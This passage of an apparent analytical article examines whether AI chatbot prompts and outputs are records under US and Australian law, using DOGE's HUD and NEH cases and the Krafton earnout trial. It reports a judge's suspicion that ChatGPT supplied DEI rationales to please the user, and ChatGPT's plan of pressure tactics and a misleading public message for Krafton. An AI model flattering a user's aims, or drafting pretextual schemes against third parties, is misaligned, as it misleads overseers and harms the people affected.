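| The audit trail as a whole | Non-record, unless the agency uses it for something such as an investigation | At any time, except for any part that is the only copy of a record |

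Only the briefing is easy to classify. The memo supports treating the prompt as a record because the agency's system captured it and the analyst used it for official work. The agency could reply that the prompt is a rough note that never circulated, and the memo classes such notes as non-records. If the prompt is a record, how long the agency must keep it depends on whether the briefing makes it redundant. Suppose the analyst asked for "options that don't require hiring anyone" and the briefing never mentions that limit. The managers would see one option and not know that the analyst had ruled out hiring before the chatbot answered. The prompt would then be evidence of how the agency reached its decision, so item 020 would not cover it. The agency would have to keep it for longer, probably with the briefing.

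The third answer is redundant if the analyst pasted it into the briefing unchanged. If the analyst cut a warning about cost, the original contains information the briefing lacks, so the agency again has a reason to keep it.

The discarded answers resemble the unused research in the memo's first scenario, but the analyst read them and chose between them. The regulations treat a working file as a record if someone circulated it and it contains unique information that helps to explain the agency's decisions. The National Archives' *Records Basics* treats a draft as a non-record only if nobody circulated it and it contains nothing unique. The discarded answers never circulated but do contain unique text, so neither description fits them. If an agency can't clearly determine whether material is a record, the regulations direct it to treat the material as one. Even then, the answers would probably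 be transitory records, which staff could delete within days. Their status matters in practice only if the agency needs them to show which alternatives it considered.

The audit trail may be a non-record as a whole, but it also holds the prompt and the third answer. If the analyst saved neither elsewhere, an administrator who clears the trail every 30 days could destroy records without authority. The agency would have to copy the prompt and answer first or keep the trail until the schedule allows their destruction.

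None of these dates applies once the agency reasonably expects a lawsuit over the permits. The memo does not govern e-discovery, so a litigation hold also covers the discarded answers if they are relevant.

### Fewer captures, fewer records

Under the memo, whether AI material counts as a record depends heavily on whether it has been captured in an agency system. Integration into the agency's systems is one of the six circumstances, and prompts and outputs appear on the list of likely records only if someone has saved them in an agency system. Capturing text from a vendor's platform also helps it count as text the agency has received. An agency that never exports its employees' sessions could therefore conclude that it has very few records to keep. If its staff used free consumer accounts, as Kingsland's city manager did, it might conclude that it has none. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn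 in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight.

That conclusion would be hard to reconcile with the statute, under which material can be appropriate for preservation even if nobody has preserved it. If the analyst's prompt is the only evidence that the agency ruled out hiring, the agency should keep it, and failing to capture it breaches that duty. The regulations on contractors also weaken the argument that vendors' copies aren't records. Under those regulations, data is a federal record if it is created for government use and falls under the government's legal control. Employees' sessions might meet that description if an enterprise contract gives the agency ownership of them, although the rule seems to have been written for contractors' research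 and reports.

The regulations separately require agencies to document how they form and carry out basic policies, including substantive decisions that officials reach orally or electronically. But an agency can meet this duty without keeping the conversation. An official can write a note for the file after a phone call, and the analyst could do the same after a chat. A briefing that listed all three options and explained the choice would probably be enough, and most managers would find it more useful than a transcript of the chat.

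Such a note can leave out important details because its author decides what goes into it. The Bellingham employee who asked ChatGPT to exclude a bidder "without explicitly saying so" would hardly have put that in a memo to the file. The duty to document works well when officials are honest and have good memories, but much less well in the cases where outsiders most want to see the log.

The usual objection to keeping everything is cost. The federal government had over 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each held one session every working day, they would produce about 850 million sessions a year. The text would be cheap to store, since at 10 kilobytes a session it would take up 8.5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, though uploaded files would add a lot. Having staff read it would be expensive,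 because at 43 seconds a session, the pace of the Cabinet Office's email review, the work would take about 10 million hours.

Nobody would need to read all of it. The main burden is asking people to classify sessions one at a time, and the National Archives already lets agencies avoid this for email. Its Capstone policy, announced in 2014, lets agencies decide how long to keep email mainly by the account holder's position. The records scholar Jason Baron explained in a court declaration about presidential records that the policy was meant to spare employees from doing recordkeeping by hand (Baron 2026). The National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* likewise allows agencies to use automated tools to capture every Signal or WhatsApp message and manage the messages by category.

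The AI memo neither forbids nor proposes a similar approach to chats. Its tests depend on what an employee did with a particular prompt or output, which usually only that employee knows. An agency could keep all of its senior officials' sessions for years and other staff's for a few months, so nobody would have to decide whether the analyst's second answer was a rough note.

### A request for a non-record

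Suppose a reporter files a FOIA request for the analyst's session while the discarded answers are still in the audit trail. The agency cannot refuse just because it has classified those answers as non-records. *Records Basics* warns that non-record reference copies may still be subject to FOIA requests and discovery. The Department of Justice's FOIA guide cites a 2023 ruling that definitions in the Federal Records Act "cannot displace" FOIA's.

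Survival alone does not bring the answers under FOIA, however, because the agency must also control them. The D.C. Circuit usually considers four factors:

1. whether the document's creator intended to keep or give up control of it
2. whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it sees fit
3. how far agency staff have read or relied on it
4. how far the agency has integrated it into its files

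The closest precedent is *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (Rao, 2021), in which a nonprofit requested about six months of web browsing histories for four officials, including the budget director and the agriculture secretary. The D.C. Circuit held that the histories were not agency records. Both agencies let employees delete most of their histories and kept the rest for only a few months. They looked at an employee's history only in special circumstances, such as suspected misconduct, and nobody had used these officials' histories for anything. Judge Rao wrote that authority to control a document is not enough if the agency does not exercise it, and that actual use is often decisive.

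The analyst's session is different because the agency chose to log it, and the prompt and third answer shaped a briefing that managers read. A requester would have a good argument that both are agency records. The discarded answers are closer to a browsing history because only the analyst read them, and the court gives weight to whether people other than the author used a document. An agency might well persuade a judge that those answers are not agency records. *Belenski* treated internet logs as public records, but under Washington State law.

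The ruling gives agencies a second reason to capture less. If an agency lets employees delete their sessions and never looks at them, its chat logs will resemble the browsing histories in the case. The court, quoting *Kissinger*, said FOIA reaches only records that agencies "have chosen to retain possession or control" of. An agency with weak retention may therefore have fewer records to keep under federal records law and fewer to disclose under FOIA.

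An agency may also be unable to search logs held by a vendor when it receives a FOIA request. In EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the digital rights group, raised this concern, pointing to an agreement between the Department of Homeland Security and OpenAI that referred to the company's own record management and storage. Even if the agency finds the text and a court considers it an agency record, the agency can still claim an exemption, such as the one for deliberation.

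### Australia's risk-based approach

In Australia, by contrast, all AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*. Agencies decide how long to keep it based on its value and the risks involved.

An agency must keep AI outputs that support high-value records, concern sensitive or high-risk matters, or help officials make decisions. It must also keep an output that serves as the main evidence of what the agency did, which is most likely when staff accept the chatbot's text with little or no change. The agency can destroy minor drafts of routine documents as a normal administrative practice once it no longer needs them.

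The two countries differ less on prompts than the starting assumption suggests, because Australian agencies will generally not have to keep a prompt unless it helps to explain an important output. If an agency decides that it needs such prompts as evidence but has no way to keep them, it may have to reconsider using AI for the task. The American memo has no similar provision, so a US agency whose chatbot does not save prompts can note that it has captured none and keep using the chatbot.

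In the permit backlog example, an official following the Australian advice would probably keep the third answer and its prompt if the managers' decision was important, and delete the discarded answers. The American schedule gives a similar result. But an Australian official needs a ground for deleting a chat because it is a record, whereas an American official can often decide that the chat was never a record.

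Australia also asks agencies to note in a record's metadata that its content is AI-generated if staff accept that content as a final record without checking it. With such a label on Everett's drone letter, later readers would have known where the text came from even without the chat.

### The Army's order to capture everything

The US Army went further a year before the National Archives issued its memo. In *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, warned that people could use AI to get around records rules and FOIA "on a large scale". ExecutiveGov dates the Army memo to August 26, 2025.

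Garciga directed the owners of Army systems and applications to capture every part of an interaction, including prompts, outputs and later revisions. They must make sure all user interactions are "retained as official records", but they must also identify which parts of an exchange qualify as official records. These instructions conflict if read literally, so the sensible reading is that the Army should capture everything first and classify it afterwards. System owners must also document the criteria and reasoning behind their classifications, and be able to retrieve prompts for FOIA requests.

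This order of work avoids the main weakness of the National Archives' approach, because an employee can't keep a chat out of the record by failing to save it. It also turns more chats into records because, according to *Records Basics*, material generally becomes a record when an agency asserts control by requiring staff to create or keep it.

The order covers only systems that the Army or its application owners run, so it would not cover a soldier's personal ChatGPT account. It leaves retention periods to the existing schedules. If the analyst worked for the Army, the two discarded answers could still be deleted within weeks, but someone would first have to review them and record why they were not worth keeping.

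## DOGE prompts withheld at the housing department and produced in a lawsuit over humanities grants

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had AI prompts on file as PDFs and Word documents but withheld them from a FOIA requester. Groups whose members had lost grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums, obtained a prompt and hundreds of ChatGPT's answers through a lawsuit. In both cases, the prompts came from staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created in January 2025 and that placed staff in agencies across the government.

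### SweetREX

DOGE's team at HUD included Christopher Sweet, then a third-year student at the University of Chicago, and Scott Langmack, who came from a property technology startup. Sweet's main job was to use AI to find rules that HUD could rescind. The team developed a tool called the SweetREX Deregulation AI Plan Builder, according to Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026).

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a presentation DOGE gave the department in summer 2025. The tool would analyze every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Attorneys would review the recommendations and HUD staff would make the final decision. But the written instructions for staff described eliminations as "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet.

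According to the presentation, SweetREX would cut the time needed to make rules by at least 90%, and reviewing more than 100,000 public comments would take an estimated 2.4 hours instead of 36. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about the existing process were "wildly incorrect". The 36-hour figure supports this criticism, because it would mean reviewers spend about 1.3 seconds on each comment.

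It is unclear whether HUD ever used the tool. The department's public inventory of AI uses doesn't list it. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that nobody could tell from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, whether SweetREX had led to a repeal.

### Democracy Forward's requests and lawsuits

The presentation became public through FOIA requests by Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit that often challenges the Trump administration. The group has sent dozens of requests about AI to more than fifteen agencies, according to its *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. The group asks for prompts and outputs as well as emails, test results and guidance.

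The records released so far show more about the agencies' plans than about their prompts. HUD released an email thread called "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets", which Langmack had forwarded in May and June 2025, along with an unredacted set of instructions for staff. The General Services Administration released a guide that told agencies to use AI to sort documents by the administration's priorities. The Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed it was using AI to choose guidance documents to repeal, but had not disclosed how it prompted the tools. Most of the requests had received no meaningful response.

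Democracy Forward sued HUD and the State Department after requests dating back to March 2025 produced nothing. Its page on the case, *FOIA Lawsuit*, lists no event after the complaint. A second suit names HUD and three other agencies. In U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Answer* (2026), filed on January 30, the four agencies admitted they had not issued decisions on any of the requests when the group sued. HUD had received its request on August 15, 2025. The agencies denied breaking the law and said the group could not compel them to release exempt records. Neither suit seems to have produced a ruling on whether HUD may withhold its prompts.

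### More than 100 withheld documents

HUD eventually gave Democracy Forward a list of more than 100 documents that it would not release, with a reason for each. WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How*, published in July 2026, reported on the list. HUD cited Exemption 5 for nearly all of them. Several file names mention prompts or GPT:

| File name | HUD's reason for withholding it |
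|---|---|
| GPT defined Econ Analysis approach 11 10 25.docx | "deliberative AI input" |
| Prompt.pdf | "deliberation of AI prompt" |
| PROMPT+AB2(alr)+ab.dox | "deliberation of AI prompt" |
| DFR Template_Workflow Prompt Directory (3).pdf | "deliberation of regulatory changes" and "presidential communications privilege" |

The names suggest that the team wrote prompts for analyzing regulations and their economic effects, but the names don't show whether anyone ran the prompts or based a policy on the answers. "DFR" may stand for direct final rule, a regulation that an agency issues without first proposing it for comment. If so, the team may have used prompts to write rules as well as to review them.

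The claim of presidential communications privilege is odd for a file at HUD, because that privilege generally covers only the president and close advisers. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that the claim raises "questions about where the prompts may have come from".

Davisson also pointed out that FOIA has no exemption for AI. But HUD's labels may just be a FOIA officer's shorthand, and an odd label doesn't invalidate a claim as long as the documents meet the conditions of Exemption 5.

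### The conditions of Exemption 5

To withhold a document as deliberative, an agency must show that the document is internal to the government (inter-agency or intra-agency), came before a decision (predecisional) and was part of the reasoning toward that decision (deliberative).

*Amara Emuwa v. DHS*, from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, is a typical example. It concerned an asylum officer's written assessment of a case. The assessment was predecisional because it was only "a recommendation to a supervisor", and deliberative because the officer wrote it to help the supervisor decide. The immigration agency withheld the officer's analysis but released the facts.

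Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency to have good reason to expect that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. For deliberative documents, that interest is mainly candor.

### Does a prompt meet them?

HUD's files probably meet the first condition more easily than a chat log would. A PDF of a prompt that Langmack shared with colleagues is an internal document, whatever he later did with it. A live chat is with a company's software, but courts have long stretched "intra-agency" to cover outside consultants. Garcia (2024), writing for the D.C. Circuit, explained that the term covers nearly all documents an agency uses in deliberating, even if an outsider wrote or received them. The Supreme Court refused in 2001 to extend it to tribes pressing their own claims to water. A chatbot vendor normally has no such stake in a housing rule, so a court could plausibly treat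 the chatbot as a consultant.

Whether a prompt is predecisional depends on what the team did with it. A draft comes before the final version, and a prompt asking which rules exceed HUD's authority comes before any repeal. But once the team runs a finished prompt on every regulation, the prompt contains the criteria the department is applying. Courts generally don't let agencies withhold such "working law" as deliberation. HUD released its instructions to staff on how to treat proposed eliminations. If HUD also adopted the instructions to the AI on how to find those eliminations, there seems to be little reason to keep them more secret.

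The hardest condition is deliberation. Davisson argues that an exchange with a chatbot can't meet it because computers "are not entitled to candor". This argument is persuasive for outputs but not for prompts, which a person wrote.

Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, compared prompting to a web search. He told WIRED that officials don't disclose their searches when they look up how other governments have handled a problem, and that working through a question can take several prompts, so "much of it is deliberative". That describes an official exploring an idea better than it describes SweetREX, since DOGE planned to put all of HUD's regulations through the same analysis. Also, even if officials needn't volunteer their searches or prompts, they may still have to release them on request. Fagan thinks agencies should, for now, indicate when they use AI to assess policy.

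Lauren Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, accuses HUD of inventing a privilege without precedent or any apparent guidance from the Justice Department. She points out that the deliberative exemption is discretionary, so HUD could have released the prompts even if they qualified. She warns that if writing or refining a prompt is exempt, the public could lose visibility into any policy "touched by an algorithm", which may soon include nearly every policy.

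Harper's warning is slightly overstated, because HUD would still have to publish a proposed repeal and the reasons for it. But those reasons might not be the criteria that led the AI to select the rule. Tori Noble, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told WIRED that the prompts are the best way to find out what officials use these tools for.

HUD probably has a good case for withholding early drafts and exploratory questions, but a poor one for withholding finished prompts that it ran on its regulations. A judge could read the files privately and decide which ones HUD may withhold, but no judge seems to have done so.

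### The canceled humanities grants

In early April 2025, DOGE staff canceled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies, the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association sued on May 1. The Authors Guild and seven individual grantees followed on May 12, and a federal court in Manhattan combined the cases.

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision. None of them mentioned ChatGPT or explained how the grants were chosen. In December the judge ordered a thorough search, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents on January 16, 2026. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the first set as complete.

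The new documents included a spreadsheet by Justin Fox, a former investment banker on DOGE's team. NEH staff had already rated Biden-era grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few similar subjects, and had marked 1,162 of them "N/A". Fox submitted the short description of each of these 1,162 grants to ChatGPT with a standard prompt. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which included the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a factual reply of less than 120 characters, starting with yes or no.

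Fox then combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a list that marked 1,057 grants as DEI. A column headed "DEI Rationale" contained either ChatGPT's exact words or a note that NEH had identified the connection. The total includes grants that NEH's staff had flagged, so ChatGPT flagged fewer than 1,057, though some news reports attributed all of them to it.

One of the grants was for $349,000 to replace the aging heating and cooling system at the High Point Museum in North Carolina. ChatGPT classified it as DEI, saying that better preservation would help provide "greater access to diverse audiences". The museum had already begun the work and recovered about 70% of the award, its director said in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Sasha Rogelberg, 2026). The spreadsheet contained 11 grants for such equipment, but ChatGPT flagged only this one and one in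 Vermont, for which it cited environmental sustainability. No one could have found this inconsistency from High Point's cancellation letter alone. The letters didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, and said the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda.

### What the witnesses said about checking

Four officials testified under oath in January 2026. Fox said he had not told ChatGPT what DEI meant and was unsure how it interpreted the term. He took no steps to ensure that ChatGPT would not discriminate by race or sex. Nathan Cavanaugh, who led the DOGE team, said they had relied on the descriptions in the spreadsheet and had not looked at the grant applications or other outside sources.

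Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, had seen some of the rationales before the cancellations but testified that he had not known ChatGPT wrote them. On April 1 he emailed Fox that there was no justification for canceling a grant whose rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. At his deposition McDonald disagreed with several rationales, including one that described a project to digitize anatomical books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity". He said this mischaracterized the grant.

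The testimony shows that ChatGPT did not make the decisions, although the spreadsheet could give that impression. Fox defended some of ChatGPT's answers as his own view. He said a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Louisianans in 1873, was rightly labeled DEI because it focused on "a specific race". Before he first met NEH's leaders, he had also searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and made lists he called the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

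ChatGPT probably changed the outcome for few grants. DOGE also reviewed about 400 grants that neither it nor NEH's staff had flagged, and canceled them unless they fit the administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so a "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. As with Bellingham's billing contract, the prompts are better evidence of officials' intentions than of the chatbot's effect.

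McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI and supplied them to please him. The person who discussed SweetREX with FedScoop had a similar worry about that tool. McMahon may be right, but ChatGPT did not flag nine of the 11 heating and cooling grants. The words "at all" in the prompt may be enough to explain the answers, because they made even a remote connection to DEI count.

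### Signal messages

DOGE members regularly talked on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New disclosures reveal how DOGE actually worked*. The court gave the plaintiffs until February 13, 2026, to seek sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. McMahon doesn't seem to have found that DOGE lost or destroyed messages, and her account of the case's history in the May opinion mentions no motion for those sanctions.

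The ChatGPT evidence was less easily lost because Fox's spreadsheet held both the prompts and the answers. The plaintiffs didn't need OpenAI's copy to see what Fox had asked. If he had typed the same questions into a temporary chat and recorded only "yes" or "no", the plaintiffs would have had to rely on his memory.

### The ruling

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on May 7, 2026. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from giving them any effect, and NEH has begun restoring grants, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* adds that the order does not require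 the government to pay immediately.

Part of the decision rested on the fact that Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH's grants, and that part would have been the same if Fox had read every application. The judge did not bar agencies from using ChatGPT to review grants. The prompts and outputs bear more directly on the constitutional claims. In one output, for example, the reason given for flagging a biography was that its subject was a Black lawyer and jurist. The plaintiffs found no grant that ChatGPT had flagged because it concerned white people or men.

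### Why the lawsuit reached the prompts

The government also claimed deliberative process privilege in the NEH case, but the court rejected the claim. On February 5, 2026, McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order*, gave the government five days to produce all 96 documents still in dispute, which it had withheld as legal advice or deliberation. Quoting an earlier D.C. Circuit decision, she reasoned that the privilege "does not enter the picture at all" when a lawsuit is about the government's intent. The plaintiffs claimed that DOGE had chosen grants for unlawful reasons, so they were entitled to see documents showing its reasons.

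Democracy Forward can't easily use this argument against HUD. Under FOIA, a requester's reasons for wanting a document generally don't matter, and Exemption 5 covers records that a litigant could not *ordinarily* obtain. The same prompt can therefore be exempt from disclosure under FOIA but available to someone who sues over the decision it influenced.

Discovery also avoided the dispute over whether DOGE is subject to FOIA. The administration says DOGE is a presidential advisory body, not an agency, and in March 2026 it asked the Supreme Court to overturn an order to give records to a watchdog group. DOGE was a defendant in the NEH case, so it had to produce relevant documents whether or not FOIA covers it. The dispute matters less for files at HUD, which is plainly an agency.

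Sworn testimony provided information that a FOIA release might not have, because FOIA entitles people to existing records but not to explanations. The spreadsheet shows that Fox's prompt did not define DEI, but it took a deposition to establish that he had not checked what definition ChatGPT was using. McDonald's ignorance of ChatGPT's role would have been even harder to prove from documents.

Judges can order agencies to release documents in FOIA cases too, but they often rely on the agency's written descriptions, and depositions are unusual. In the NEH case, the judge could test the government's claim that its record was complete, and rejected it. A less skeptical judge might have accepted the original 27 documents. The plaintiffs still didn't get the documents about ChatGPT until more than eight months after they sued.

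Material obtained in discovery doesn't automatically become public. People outside the case can read Fox's prompt because the plaintiffs filed it in court, and the American Council of Learned Societies posted 39 exhibits and videos of the four depositions online. The administration tried to have videos of Fox and Cavanaugh taken down, but the judge refused. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes her view that the public interest in transparency is "at its apex" when officials act in their official roles.

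### Who can sue

Only someone with standing to sue can get discovery, and in federal court standing requires a concrete injury. The individual grantees had lost money, and the associations could sue on behalf of members who had. But McMahon had dismissed the plaintiffs' broader claims about program closures and staff cuts at NEH, partly for lack of standing, so the case went forward only on the canceled grants.

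A tenant or lender who lost a protection when HUD repealed a rule might have standing to sue, but a repeal that officials are only considering normally injures nobody. Even after a repeal, a court would usually review it on the record that HUD compiled, without discovery, unless the challenger gave the judge a good reason to look further. Evidence that an AI tool had selected the rule for repeal might help, but according to WIRED, no US law requires agencies to disclose that they used AI to make or repeal a rule. Anyone can file a FOIA request without showing an injury, so Democracy Forward could ask for HUD's prompts before the department had repealed anything.

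## Krafton's ChatGPT exchanges as trial evidence

Private companies don't have to answer FOI requests, but an opponent in a lawsuit can demand their chats, just as the humanities groups demanded DOGE's. In November 2025, the ChatGPT chats of Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean game publisher Krafton, became evidence in a trial over control of a studio that Krafton had bought. In her March 16 ruling, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery cites ChatGPT's advice by exhibit number, as she does Slack messages and emails. She doesn't discuss whether a chatbot conversation is a special kind of document or mention any claim of privilege, an issue other courts had to consider in 2026.

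### The purchase and the earnout

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds Entertainment, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also agreed to an earnout, an additional payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would pay $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters, so it would owe the full $250 million if that revenue reached about $150 million.

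A buyer can avoid paying an earnout by holding back the product that would trigger it. The contract therefore left control of the studio's operations, including launches, with founders Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire and the studio's manager, Ted Gill. They would keep that control as long as any one of the three still worked there, and Krafton could fire them only for narrowly defined causes.

By May 2025 the studio was preparing to sell an unfinished "early access" version of *Subnautica 2* in August. Krafton's finance staff projected an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case, while an internal analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Kim had led the purchase and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

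### Project X

On June 2 Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim on Slack that firing the executives for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and could expose Krafton to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park that under this contract "we can only be dragged around". At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio.

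Kim also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed, and shared the resulting "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario" with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy. Its summary had five headings. Will found that over the next month Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations", and she matched three of the five to what it did:

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
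| Keep repeating that quality and fan trust come first | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights on Steam (an online game store) and consoles | Kept control of the studio's Steam access, so it could not release the game |
| Prepare materials for a legal defense | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

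When talks stalled on June 27, Yoon told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1 Krafton sent all three executives termination letters that cited only their intention to release the game prematurely. Fortis Advisors, which represents the studio's former shareholders, sued nine days later.

### What the chats added

Fortis could have shown Kim's motive without ChatGPT. Kim had told Park that the contract was a "bad deal", and a Krafton employee had written in May that colleagues seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay. ChatGPT's no-deal strategy added a single document containing both the pressure tactics and the public explanation for them. It advised Krafton to talk about quality while locking down the studio's publishing rights. Will connects this advice to the message on the websites, but it also resembles the termination letters, which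 warned that an early release would damage the game's reputation.

The strategy is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the takeover. Yoon was already circulating a draft announcement to fans on June 4, and Will does not date the strategy, which comes later in her account. Krafton might have thought of blocking the Steam release without ChatGPT.

The case didn't depend on the chats either. By the trial, Krafton no longer cited a premature release as grounds for the firings, and argued instead that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will rejected both arguments, mainly because the contract required an intent to deceive. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles, and the executives had downloaded the data to protect the studio.

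She added that Krafton would not have fired them over the downloads anyway, because its real concern was the earnout. To support this, she quoted Kim's Slack message about ChatGPT's answer and cited the no-deal strategy in a footnote. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Mayer Brown lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, correctly states that the court expressly relied on the exchanges to establish pretext. However, its title makes the chats sound more decisive than they were.

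Some press coverage also drew a lesson about AI that isn't in the ruling. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Will had said executives are expected to exercise independent human judgment, but the opinion contains no such passage. The same plan from a human consultant would presumably have hurt Krafton just as much.

### The remedy and the settlement

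Will reinstated Gill as the studio's chief executive, with control over the launch, and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She didn't reinstate the founders, because the contract let the sellers keep control as long as one of the three was employed. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time between Gill's termination and her ruling. That moved the deadline from December 31, 2025 to September 15, 2026, and the sellers kept an option to add six months. She left money damages for a second phase of the case.

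Krafton told the gaming site Wccftech (2026) that it respectfully disagreed with the ruling and was evaluating its options. A day later it announced a May release and said it looked forward to working with Gill. PC Gamer, in *Subnautica 2 set for early access release in May*, took this as a sign that Krafton would not challenge the ruling. In a filing on March 20, however, the developers accused Krafton of leaking the release date to undermine Gill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling* (2026).

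Krafton doesn't seem to have appealed. The game came out in May and sold more than 4 million copies, enough to trigger the earnout. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reports that by July 1 the two sides had settled and agreed to dismiss all pending proceedings. Gill left again, and Krafton will pay bonuses to everyone at the studio over three years.

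### The deleted chats

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted "specific, relevant ChatGPT logs". Will mentions this only in a footnote to her 91-page opinion. The deleted logs included the chat in which ChatGPT told Kim that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. Will doesn't identify the others.

The court knew about that answer because Kim had passed it on to Park over Slack and was also questioned about it at trial. His message reads, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out." The words "starts to" may mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, but one sentence isn't enough to confirm that, and it omits what Kim asked. The no-deal strategy was available in full because Kim had shared it with Yoon, though Will doesn't mention whether the chat that produced it survived.

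Will gives no date for the deletions. She doesn't decide whether Kim had a duty to keep the chats when he deleted them, and she doesn't draw an inference from their absence or impose a sanction. Dhanawade and colleagues thought the deletions might become important in the damages phase, but the settlement came first.

### How a litigation hold reaches chats

The duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues, once a party knows or should know that information may be relevant to future litigation, according to a federal judge's ruling in Ohio summarized by the law firm Sidley. Park warned of a lawsuit 38 days before Fortis filed one. An opponent could use a message like hers to argue that the duty had already begun, although Will did not rule on the point. A chatbot prompt can be used the same way. If a manager asks whether the company could be sued for firing someone, the prompt is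 evidence that the manager anticipated a lawsuit.

The company then has to tell everyone who might have relevant chats, including its executives, to keep them. Will doesn't say whether Kim used an enterprise account, which an administrator could usually have preserved centrally, or a consumer account, which he would have had to export himself.

If a junior employee discussed a dispute on a consumer account, the company might argue that the chats are outside its "possession, custody, or control". The opponent could then subpoena the employee. The company would find it much harder to argue this about a chief executive's chats on company business. In either case, it should ask the account holder to keep the chats, because otherwise a judge may not accept that it took reasonable steps to preserve them.

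Telling people not to delete chats is not enough if software deletes them automatically. In July 2026 a federal court in Illinois found that the insurer Cincinnati had intentionally failed to preserve evidence, according to Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026). The policyholder had complained that Cincinnati never suspended automatic deletion of employees' files and underwriting files. After the court told Cincinnati to search employees' inboxes as well as its claims system, the insurer reported that some of these files were gone. A company that searches only its central systems could miss chats in the same way.

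Employees' individual settings also need checking. In a Delaware Court of Chancery case, a hedge fund's head trader admitted that he had set his iPhone to delete texts after 30 days and left it that way even after receiving a litigation hold. A chatbot's temporary mode poses much the same problem. The closest precedent may be a May 2026 ruling in which the same court imposed sanctions over lost Signal messages in a lawsuit about World Wrestling Entertainment's merger (Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*).

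A company does not have to keep every chat forever. The Mayer Brown lawyers advise applying a retention policy to chats, as companies do to other unprivileged communications. A company that routinely deletes chats after 60 days can defend the practice until it has reason to expect a lawsuit. It is much harder to defend an employee who deletes only the relevant chats.

### What Rule 37(e) would require

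Krafton was in a state court, so the federal rule on lost electronic evidence did not apply. But Kim's deleted chat is a useful example of how a federal judge would have to reason under Rule 37(e):

1. Kim must have had a duty to preserve the chat when he deleted it. Without a date, nobody can decide this from the opinion.
2. He must have failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. Deliberate deletion would normally meet this condition.
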